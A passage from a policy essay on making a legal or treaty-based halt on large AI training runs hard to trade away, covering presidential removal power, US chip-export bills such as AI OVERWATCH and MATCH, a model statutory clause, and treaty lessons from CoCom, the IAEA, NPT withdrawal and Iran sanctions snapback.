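Someone must also have the right to sue. Congress can let anyone bring a case, as it did in the Endangered Species Act, but the Supreme Court held in 1992 that plaintiffs must still have suffered a concrete harm. Fear of a future AI disaster might not count. A rival developer that had obeyed the halt would have a much better claim, because an exemption would let its competitor train a better model. The rival would also gain if the court cancelled the exemption, whereas Nvidia risks losing its export licences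 if it challenges the charge on them.

*Learning Resources* may help such plaintiffs, but less than the result suggests. Roberts argued that Congress does not hand over enormous powers in vague language, even in an emergency, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Three more reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. The ruling also left intact the president's emergency power to block imports and exports. A president could still use that power to add restrictions on AI companies, for good or bad reasons, but it does not authorise him to waive a ban that Congress has enacted.

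### Independent officials after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The five-keyholder schemes work only if the president cannot dismiss the keyholders for refusing to sign. Until recently Congress could have tried to protect them by copying the Federal Trade Commission, whose five members served seven-year terms and could be removed only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. In March 2025 Trump fired two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his priorities.

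On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissals six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so anyone who exercises it must answer to him. The commission writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, all of which the Court considers executive work. A board that licensed training runs would do much the same. Congress could still create the board, but it probably could not stop a president from firing its members.

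The Federal Reserve is an exception, at least for now. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the justices ruled five to four that Lisa Cook could stay on the Fed's board while her case continued, as reported in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Court relied on the Fed's resemblance to the national banks of the early republic, and an AI agency has no comparable historical precedent.

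The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the tools Congress has left, including Senate confirmation, supermajority votes and quorum requirements (the minimum number of members a board needs to act). These could be effective if chips stop by default. Suppose four of five members must sign to lift a halt and two refuse. The president can fire both, but only three members remain. If the statute bars temporary appointees from signing, he then needs the Senate to confirm at least one replacement.

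A president could use the same tools to end an emergency halt if the board has to vote to extend it. In the scheme with a 14-day emergency halt, the president could fire three members and wait for the halt to lapse. Trump similarly left the National Labor Relations Board with two members when he dismissed Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025. The board needed three to decide cases and could not decide any again until December, after the Senate had confirmed new members. Congress should therefore impose the halt itself and let the board decide only on exemptions.

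None of this helps if members would rather sign than lose their jobs. A president could also fill the whole board with allies over time if the Senate agreed. Supermajority rules protect a halt better when both parties have seats on the board, but a president can leave the other party's seats empty.

Congress could also give judges a role, since presidents cannot fire them. The court that approves surveillance warrants under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a precedent, but it refused only about a dozen of some 34,000 requests in its first 33 years. The government's defenders point out that the judges required changes to many requests before approving them, but the court normally heard only the government's side. A court reviewing exemptions from a halt would need to hear someone argue against each one, and nobody knows whether the Supreme Court would allow judges to do this work.

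Officials who only investigate are easier to protect from removal by the president. The Supreme Court repeated in *Slaughter* that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" are not necessarily executive. The Government Accountability Office already audits agencies for Congress, and its head serves a 15-year term that the president cannot cut short. The office could inspect chip records and publish what officials did about failed checks, but it could not sign licences or punish anyone.

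### What should expire

Lawmakers often add an end date so that a power does not outlast the need for it, but end dates have a poor record. A national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents usually do. Dozens remain in force, including one President Carter declared during the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979. The previous export control law lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept its controls going under emergency powers until Congress replaced it in 2018.

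Another drawback of an end date for a halt is that it gives everyone a date to bargain over, as 10 January does in the truce with China. It makes more sense for exemptions to expire and for the halt to continue until Congress lifts it. Lawmakers who worry about an endless halt could require a public vote every two years, with the halt staying in place if no vote is held.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act as a test

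Congress may soon use several of these tools on chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act, sponsored in the Senate by Republican Jim Banks, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply, break existing rules on buyers or help unauthorised users gain remote access. It would also have to license exports individually instead of giving blanket approval, according to a statement by Banks's office in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Faisal reports that Congress would have 30 days to block licences for these chips.

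Banks has reason to want this in a statute. In 2025 the Senate passed his GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia, with the White House's support, lobbied successfully to have it removed from the annual defence bill. At a hearing on 3 December 2026 Banks told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Banks's office says the administration adopted the bill's core principles in its H200 rule of January 2026, but BIS can rewrite that rule without asking Congress.

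Nvidia and AMD tried again this year, asking the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, as Mills (2026) reported in September in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. The bill's prospects improved in November for an unrelated reason. Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that news of Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent had made Congress more likely to act (Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026)). Supporters of a halt may likewise have to draft their bill in advance and wait for a scandal or an accident.

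By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add AI OVERWATCH, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. As of 4 December congressional leaders had not released the final text, which still needed votes in both chambers and Trump's signature. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and the only Trump veto it overrode in his first term was of a defence bill. That makes the bill an attractive way to pass provisions a president dislikes.

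The White House's position is less clear than it was on GAIN AI. Banks presents his bill as writing Trump's own policy into law. That is a fair description of the Blackwell ban, since Trump has kept those chips out of China. It fits the review of older chips less well, because Trump wants American companies to keep selling them. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that lawmakers were still seeking Trump's approval.

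If the bill passes, the Blackwell ban would be its strongest protection against export limits being traded away in negotiations, because Trump could not offer Blackwell-class chips at a summit without first going back to Congress. But if the 18-month ban began this December, it would end around June 2028, and both companies and Chinese negotiators could plan for that date.

The 30-day review window would do much less. Because of *Chadha*, Congress could block a licence only by passing a law over the president's likely veto. The delay also wouldn't put much pressure on a president facing an embargo. In the earlier invented example, factories had 60 days of mineral stocks, so a 30-day review would end before the shortage began and make giving in no harder. The review's main value would be publicity. Banks's summary of the bill also mentions nothing that would stop BIS from suspending the Affiliates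 Rule again in January.

### A model clause

A halt statute could combine the tools that have worked best. In plain words, its core might read:

1. No one may carry out a training run above the ceiling in this Act. The Halt Board may lower the ceiling. Only Congress may raise it or suspend the halt, by passing a law.
2. The Board may exempt a single run, for up to 90 days, if four of its five Senate-confirmed members sign and publish a finding that the run will not add to the danger this Act addresses. Vacancies do not reduce the number required, and temporary members may not sign.
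3. In any decision under this Act, officials may consider only that danger. They may not consider trade, minerals, revenue, or a company's politics.
4. No one may give or accept money, tariffs, shares, purchases, investments or favours in connection with such a decision, under this or any other law. Inspection fees must be published, cover only costs and be the same whatever the decision.
5. Anyone harmed by a breach, including a competitor that obeyed the halt, may sue. An exemption granted in breach of this Act is void, and the run stays stopped while the court decides.
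6. The Government Accountability Office may see all records, and must report every 90 days on failed checks and what officials did about them.

The table applies the clause to the five ways of trading, using a real case for each.

| Way of trading | Real case | Effect of the clause | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension by order | BIS extends the pause on the Affiliates Rule | Congress would have to pass a law | A frightened Congress passes one |
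| Sale of exemptions | 25 percent charge on the H200 | The exemption is void and a rival can sue | Donations or favours that nobody can link to the decision |
| Slack enforcement | Smuggled Nvidia chips | Auditors publish the failed checks | Officials read the report and do nothing |
| Exchange for a rival's concession | Minerals at Busan | The president cannot offer the halt alone | Congress approves the exchange |
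| Diversion to another purpose | Suspected in the June 2026 order against Anthropic | Officials must apply one ceiling to every developer | Officials inspect their critics more often, or use export law instead |

The biggest gap is lax enforcement, because the clause cannot make a reluctant department investigate. Courts generally let the executive decide which violations to pursue, and the majority in *Slaughter* treated that discretion as part of the president's power. A public audit might still embarrass officials into acting, and a competitor might sue the violator directly.

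Officials could also evade the third part by disguising their reasons. A board that wanted rare earths could publish a finding about safety. Courts sometimes reject such pretexts, as the Supreme Court did in 2019 when it blocked the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because its stated reason was contrived. But in 2018 it upheld Trump's travel ban on national security grounds despite his public remarks about Muslims. A court would probably defer to a president on AI in the same way, so the requirement for four signatures matters more than the ban on bad motives.

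The clause covers training, so it would not have applied to Anthropic's finished models in June 2026. The Commerce Department could still send another company the same kind of letter under export law. To close that gap, Congress would have to limit those letters too, perhaps by making them expire after 30 days unless a court or Congress approved an extension.

### The case against insulation

Critics of insulation can quote the Supreme Court's majority in *Slaughter*, which wrote that when officials use power badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". A board that could stop the country's most valuable industry for years, with members the president could not control, would be hard to reconcile with that principle. The majority added that agencies independent of the president are still subject to politics, since they tend to become more obedient to Congress. The accounting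 board, for example, relaxed its rules under congressional pressure in 2009.

This objection is strongest against a board that decides by itself whether to have a halt. Under the model clause, elected legislators decide that, and the board can only tighten the ceiling or exempt particular runs. Voters could still punish members of Congress for keeping a bad halt or trading away a good one, but they would find it harder to tell who was responsible, because a president and several hundred legislators could each blame the others.

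A halt could also prove unnecessary, or a rival might ignore it while the United States obeyed it. Under current Senate rules, 41 senators, who may represent little more than a tenth of the population, can block most bills. They could keep a useless halt in force or demand favours for ending it, which would move the bargaining from the White House to the Senate. Congress could reduce this risk by promising a vote within 30 days, without a filibuster, whenever four board members recommend lifting the halt. Each chamber could still break the promise by changing its rules.

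Exemptions for single runs would help with smaller mistakes but would be a poor response to a rival racing ahead. A president facing such a rival would probably claim a constitutional power to act without Congress. The statute might do better to plan for this, for example by allowing a short suspension when the board and the auditors both confirm that another state has broken the agreement. But any such exception would give people who wanted to end the halt a reason to exaggerate the evidence of a breach.

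The last objection is that the effort might be wasted, because one Congress cannot bind the next. Congress restricted exports of American crude oil in 1975, after the Arab oil embargo, and the restrictions lasted 40 years. In December 2015, Republicans who wanted to end them made a deal with Democrats who wanted to extend tax credits for wind and solar power, and Congress put both measures in a spending bill needed to keep the government open.

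## Share the power among states: treaty design and its limits

No foreign government had a vote when Congress traded away the oil export restrictions in 2015. A treaty would give other states a say over a halt. If the United States had promised China not to allow training runs above a certain size, a president who wanted to sell an exemption would have to get China's consent, hide the sale, or openly break the promise.

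Presidents have also left treaties without asking Congress. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 on six months' notice, and a court dismissed a lawsuit by members of Congress who objected. Trump left a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without its approval or a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but nobody has tested that law. How well a treaty protects a halt therefore depends largely on what the other members can do when one of them cheats or leaves.

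### Who decides under the draft agreement

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 has two governing bodies. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body coordinates inspections, keeps the chip register and proposes rule changes. Its Director-General serves a four-year term, which the council can renew once or end at any time. Either council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

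Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member country would have to move every group of chips above the 16-H100 limit into a declared site. Companies could still own the chips but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. Governments would update the register every 90 days. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would provide continuous checks on use at the sites.

| Decision | Who must agree | If they disagree |
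|---|---|---|
| Change the ceiling on training runs for good | Both council members | The old ceiling stays |
| Change it in an emergency | The Director-General, for 30 days | The old ceiling returns |
| Exempt a type of work, such as medical AI | The Director-General, unless either member vetoes it | No exemption |
| Sell chipmaking machines to another member | Both council members | No sale |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | Both council members | No inspection |
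| Switch off chips remotely | Both council members, under the general consensus rule | The chips stay on |
| Amend the agreement | Both council members | No change |

Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. The rule would stop either government from selling exemptions by itself, but the two could still agree to loosen the halt, and they have already traded the Affiliates Rule for minerals at Busan. Other member countries could recommend amendments but not vote on them.

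Governments could also bargain over smaller decisions under the treaty. China wants advanced chipmaking machines, and under the draft the council can approve their sale after weighing the risk that the buyer will divert them or leave the agreement. An American president who wanted China to buy soybeans might be too willing to judge that risk low. Inspectors from either country can refuse to approve a medium-sized training run, so one government could hold up the other's permitted research until it got a tariff cut. Each government could also grant a special exemption to a project the other favoured.

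The draft is weakest on inspections, because a council member suspected of hiding chips could veto the inspection of its own site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection requested by one member goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Even so, no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, probably because a public accusation damages relations and may turn out to be wrong. The draft partly makes up for its veto by letting the United States and China each run their own intelligence effort and by giving both everything the technical body learns.

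The veto also lets a government weaken the halt by refusing to update it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, after five years a training run at the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations when the halt began. Unless the draft's restrictions on research prevent such improvements, the council will have to lower the ceiling repeatedly, and a government that wants a looser halt can veto each reduction.

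For serious violations, the council can demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions, again by consensus. Because the council may not reach consensus, the draft allows any member with credible evidence to act alone as a last resort, using measures including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes. The council reviews the action afterwards. The threat of such action might deter a small country. Carrying it out against the United States or China would risk war with a nuclear power, and a government facing that risk might well prefer to accept a trade concession and say nothing.

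### CoCom's veto and what replaced it

From 1950 to 1994, the Western allies shared control over technology exports through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which kept common lists of goods that its members would not sell to communist countries. CoCom eventually had 17 members and worked without a treaty. A member that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask for an exception, and any other member could veto the request.

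The veto was strongest when one government was determined to use it. During the détente of the 1970s, members granted many exceptions, and by the end of the decade the United States was the largest applicant. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Washington announced that it would oppose all exceptions for Soviet buyers, and it kept that policy until 1989. Because a single refusal could block an exception, no ally could get around the policy by offering concessions to the other members.

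But a veto applies only to sales that someone submits for approval. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. It told Japanese officials that the machines were simpler models, which did not need CoCom's approval. An employee of a trading company involved in the sale reported it to CoCom in 1985. Japan's trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. The ministry took the case seriously only in 1987, after Washington applied pressure and Norwegian investigators found evidence in Norway, where the machines' controllers came from.

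Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, agree on lists of sensitive goods but cannot veto each other's exports. If one member refuses a sale, another can make it and report it afterwards. Changes to the lists need consensus among all members, including Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies found the lists hard to update, and by 2024 several of them were adopting matching controls on quantum computers and chipmaking tools outside the arrangement.

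Letting each government make its own licensing decisions is tolerable for goods that become dangerous in quantity, because a few bad sales do limited harm. A halt that worked this way would be almost useless, because a developer would need only one government's permission to train a dangerous model. Wassenaar's rules are also badly suited to a halt because any member can loosen its own controls alone, but tightening the common list requires every member's agreement.

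### Inspectors and the right to leave

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its 35-member board decides by vote, and no state has a veto. The lack of a veto helped in Iran's case, though the process was slow. An opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear sites in August 2002, the board found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006.

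States can also trade their votes. In January 2006 the American ambassador in Delhi said publicly that India's nuclear deal with the United States would die in Congress unless India voted against Iran on the board. India did so the next month. Its government denied that the deal had influenced the vote, and India had its own reasons to oppose an Iranian bomb. A larger council would expose a halt to the same kind of pressure, since each new member would want things from Washington and Beijing.

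The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two North Korean sites after finding signs of undeclared plutonium. North Korea gave notice the following month, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors, so threatening to leave had earned it a large reward.

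That deal collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and claimed that it had to give only one more day's notice because it had given the rest in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The treaty's members have never agreed on whether it legally left, and the chairs of their conferences have kept its nameplate themselves to avoid ruling on the question.

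Three months' notice was at least useful for nuclear weapons, because building a bomb takes longer, but a large data centre could reach the draft agreement's ceiling within hours. Scher and colleagues ask for 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or have them destroyed. They acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear treaty despite the prospect of sanctions. A small country might hand over its chips under pressure, but the United States or China almost certainly wouldn't, because each would have the chips on its own soil and a seat on the council overseeing the handover.

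### Sanctions that a veto could not stop

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a clever way around the Security Council veto. The United States and its European partners were willing to lift UN sanctions, but they feared that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them. The negotiators therefore made the return of sanctions the default. If a participant formally complained of serious violations, the sanctions would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Vetoing that resolution would only ensure that the sanctions returned. Diplomats called this procedure "snapback".

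The mechanism worked as written when Britain, France and Germany used it on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. That was a trade, but all three conditions concerned the nuclear danger. Iran did not meet them. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay both failed. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

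An automatic penalty still needs a government to trigger it, and others can put pressure on that government. Trump abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed American sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. In January 2020, his administration threatened a 25 percent tariff on European cars unless Britain, France and Germany formally accused Iran of breaking the deal. They did so within days, although European officials said they had already decided to. Later that year, the administration tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions itself, but 13 of the Security Council's 15 members objected that the United States was no longer a participant in the deal.

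The Europeans were also slow to use snapback. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, in April 2021, but they waited more than four years, partly because snapback would end what remained of the deal. They triggered the mechanism shortly before it was due to expire in October 2025. Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions, but they declared the sanctions invalid and refused to enforce them. Snapback had no means of compelling them to inspect Iranian cargo.

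### Supplier states as keyholders

Four places outside the United States and China control inputs needed to make advanced AI chips. Each is already a kind of keyholder, because it can refuse to supply a country that breaks a halt.

| Place | Input | Main companies | Effect of refusing to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines, parts and repairs | ASML | No new advanced plants; existing ones decline as parts wear out |
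| Japan | Chipmaking chemicals and coating machines | Tokyo Electron, JSR, Shin-Etsu | Plants slow down as chemical stocks run out |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of the processors | TSMC | Most new AI chips stop arriving within months |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | Manufacturers cannot finish most AI chips |

These powers work slowly because chips that already exist keep running. If every supplier stopped deliveries and a fifth of the working chips wore out each year, about 10 million of the 20.2 million advanced chips that Epoch AI counted would still work after three years. Suppliers therefore can't stop a forbidden training run, but they can make a state worse off over time for leaving a halt, and they can refuse to help two great powers that have agreed to abandon it.

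Supplier states may also use their position for other purposes. In July 2019, Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, after South Korean courts ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers. Japan cited security concerns, but it lifted the restrictions in March 2023, soon after South Korea offered to pay the compensation through a South Korean foundation.

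Under the draft agreement, the four suppliers would give up the freedom to sell chips and machines but would get no vote. One remedy is to require the consent of, say, two of them for any decision that loosens the halt. They would still have no vote on punishing violations, because all four depend on the United States for their security and China would expect them to side with the United States. This requirement would at least make a private bargain between Washington and Beijing harder.

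Taiwan is an awkward keyholder because China claims it as its territory and would not accept it as a state with a vote. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could let inspectors into TSMC's factories, but it would not give Taiwan a say over the ceiling.

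### The MATCH Act: pressure from one state

The United States usually gets its partners to align their chip controls by acting first and then persuading them. It restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China on its own in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands announced plans for similar controls the following year, as CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* recounts. Gaps remain. American companies may not repair machines in Chinese plants that make advanced chips, but the Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

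The MATCH Act, the pending bill on chipmaking machines, would set allies a deadline rather than rely on persuasion. The version introduced in the spring, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), gives allied supplier countries 150 days to adopt controls equivalent to the American ones. The administration can extend this once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps". After that, the United States must apply its own rules to the ally's exports, claiming authority over any machine that contains American parts or chips made with American technology.

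An endorsement published by the office of Senator Ricketts (2026), the bill's Senate sponsor, calls for alignment "through diplomacy if possible, but unilaterally if necessary". Supporters have reason to worry about delay, since a single reluctant supplier can undo everyone else's restraint and China can stockpile machines while the allies talk. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* concludes that allies' enforcement capacity and willingness to act matter as well as their legal powers.

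The Dutch government is trying to stop the bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). He complained that the restrictions would cover machines that cannot make AI chips, and said that even if Congress passed the bill, "we will seek to prevent it from taking effect" (Xinhua, *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act*, 2026). His first aim is to have it removed from the defence bill (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Money is part of the dispute, because Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue.

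He may at least get a delay. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considers the bill too broad and has said it may be postponed until next year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

Washington has tried before to impose its export controls on firms in allied countries. In June 1982 President Reagan extended a ban on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to the foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies. Britain and France ordered firms on their territory to deliver anyway, and Reagan lifted the ban in November. The Netherlands depends more heavily on American technology than those firms did, so it might not be able to resist in the same way. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* calls the bill's premise that Washington can align its allies' controls "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous".

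Unlike shared control, the MATCH Act gives allies no vote and no remedy if a president weakens the American controls. If an ally weakens its controls after aligning, however, the Act requires the United States to reimpose its own within 60 days. The allies would be enforcing a policy that Washington could still trade away, as it did with the H200, and their companies would have given up sales for nothing.

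Just Security, a law and policy website, describes a more equal alternative, a "CoCom 2.0" in which the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan would agree on controls. The STRIDE Act, which a House committee has approved, would direct the Secretary of State to work out shared objectives with allies. If such a group had existed with CoCom's old veto on exceptions, the Netherlands could have blocked the H200 sales, so the United States would probably resist such an arrangement. Even if the United States accepted it, a group of US allies controlling exports to China would be a poor model for a halt that China has to join.

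### Writing a treaty that is harder to trade

Negotiators could keep the halt out of trade talks by giving it separate officials, meetings and renewal dates. The treaty could also require members to publish every side agreement about the halt, with unpublished ones being void. None of this would stop two presidents from linking the halt to trade in private. But if the halt didn't expire on the same day as a tariff truce, neither side could demand a concession simply for renewing the halt.

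Unrelated disputes can still damage an agreement. In January 1980, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the SALT II missile treaty because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and the Senate never approved it. The United States and the Soviet Union still kept roughly to the treaty's limits until 1986, because each wanted the other to do so.

Responses to a breach should start automatically, but snapback's 30 days would be far too slow to stop a training run. In that time, 10,000 H100s at half speed could do 13 times the computation the draft's ceiling allows. A treaty could instead respond in two steps. If inspectors could not enter a site or account for its chips, the site would have to power down within a day. If the problem lasted 30 days, all members would stop supplying chips, parts and repairs to the country responsible unless the council voted unanimously to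 excuse it. Under this rule, the accused country couldn't block the penalty, and its accuser would have to approve any pardon in a recorded vote.

Automatic penalties make false alarms more harmful. The treaty should therefore list the facts that trigger them, such as missing chips or a locked gate, and not rely on judgments about a country's intentions. The penalty should also leave the halt in place for everyone else. Many arms treaties let a member suspend its own obligations when another cheats, but here that would let other members respond to one forbidden training run with another.

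A treaty could do more to discourage withdrawal than require a year's notice. Scher and colleagues mention several stronger options that their draft leaves out. Members could rely on expiring licences that several governments must renew, or keep important data centres in other countries, which could seize them if the owner left. The host countries would then become keyholders whom others could bribe or threaten. The draft does let the council cap yearly chip production to stop members from stockpiling chips before they announce their departure.

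An exemption from a halt would be worth less to a company if its rivals got it too. World trade rules have long required members to extend a tariff cut offered to one partner to all the others. A halt treaty could likewise require that any exemption granted to one member's company be open to every member's companies on the same terms. No developer could then buy a lead over its rivals through an exemption, and a government that wanted to help a favored domestic company would have to help that company's rivals too. However, any exemption that was granted would be more dangerous, because a dozen companies might use it.

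### Deadlock, collusion and distrust

The more governments that must agree to a halt, the more likely they are to disagree when one is urgently needed. Under the draft, the Director-General can tighten the ceiling for 30 days, after which either country can let the change lapse. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a voting rule that could reduce this problem. A two-thirds vote can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the result binds even members who voted against it. In practice, members have made these decisions by consensus, perhaps because holdouts knew they could be outvoted.

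A two-member council can't have a two-thirds vote. It could instead keep an emergency ceiling in place until both members agreed to end it, following the principle that starting a halt should take fewer signatures than lifting one. But that rule would let one government use a doubtful alarm to hold back the other's AI industry. Limiting how far an emergency order could lower the ceiling would contain the damage.

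Great powers also make deals at the expense of others. To end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey without consulting Turkey, and his officials denied the bargain for years. The trade was probably a good one because it reduced the danger of nuclear war. A secret agreement to let one American and one Chinese company train above the ceiling would increase danger, and the draft would let the two governments make it legal by amending the text. By contrast, an amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty needs approval from a majority of all members, including every recognised nuclear power, and the treaty has never been amended.

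Smaller states might reasonably ask why they should join. Scher and colleagues would reward members with access to chips, and they presume in their draft that exporters will refuse to sell to outsiders. Their group, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud services could deter outsiders without universal membership. The coalition would have some time to do so. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

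China's distrust is harder to deal with. Its regulator has accused Nvidia of building back doors into the H20, and Beijing would be asked to accept monitoring devices for chips that an American company designed. The consensus rule on remote deactivation would reassure China, because nobody could switch off its chips without its agreement. For the same reason, the switch would be useless if China cheated. Scher and colleagues also describe mutual kill switches that would let either country permanently disable the other's data centres. Those would work against a cheat but also tempt each side to strike first in a crisis.

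Physical inspection avoids that dilemma because it relies on people and cameras instead of a switch. It would be slower and more intrusive, and American companies would have to let Chinese inspectors into buildings that hold their most valuable secrets.

### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have begun to discuss these dangers alongside trade. In September 2026 they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The same talks covered tariff cuts and a Chinese promise to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal (Fortune, *China and the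 U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

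Scher and colleagues describe a possible six-stage path to their agreement. The first stage begins with a joint declaration by the two heads of state on responsible AI, and the second adds secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. Limits on training come only in the third. The Trump-Xi pledges contain parts of the first two stages, but not the sharing of information about chips and training runs that later limits would need.

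In a separate effort, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

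Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Washington and Beijing have an earlier deadline, since their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Their presidents agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it, but officials still have to settle the terms.
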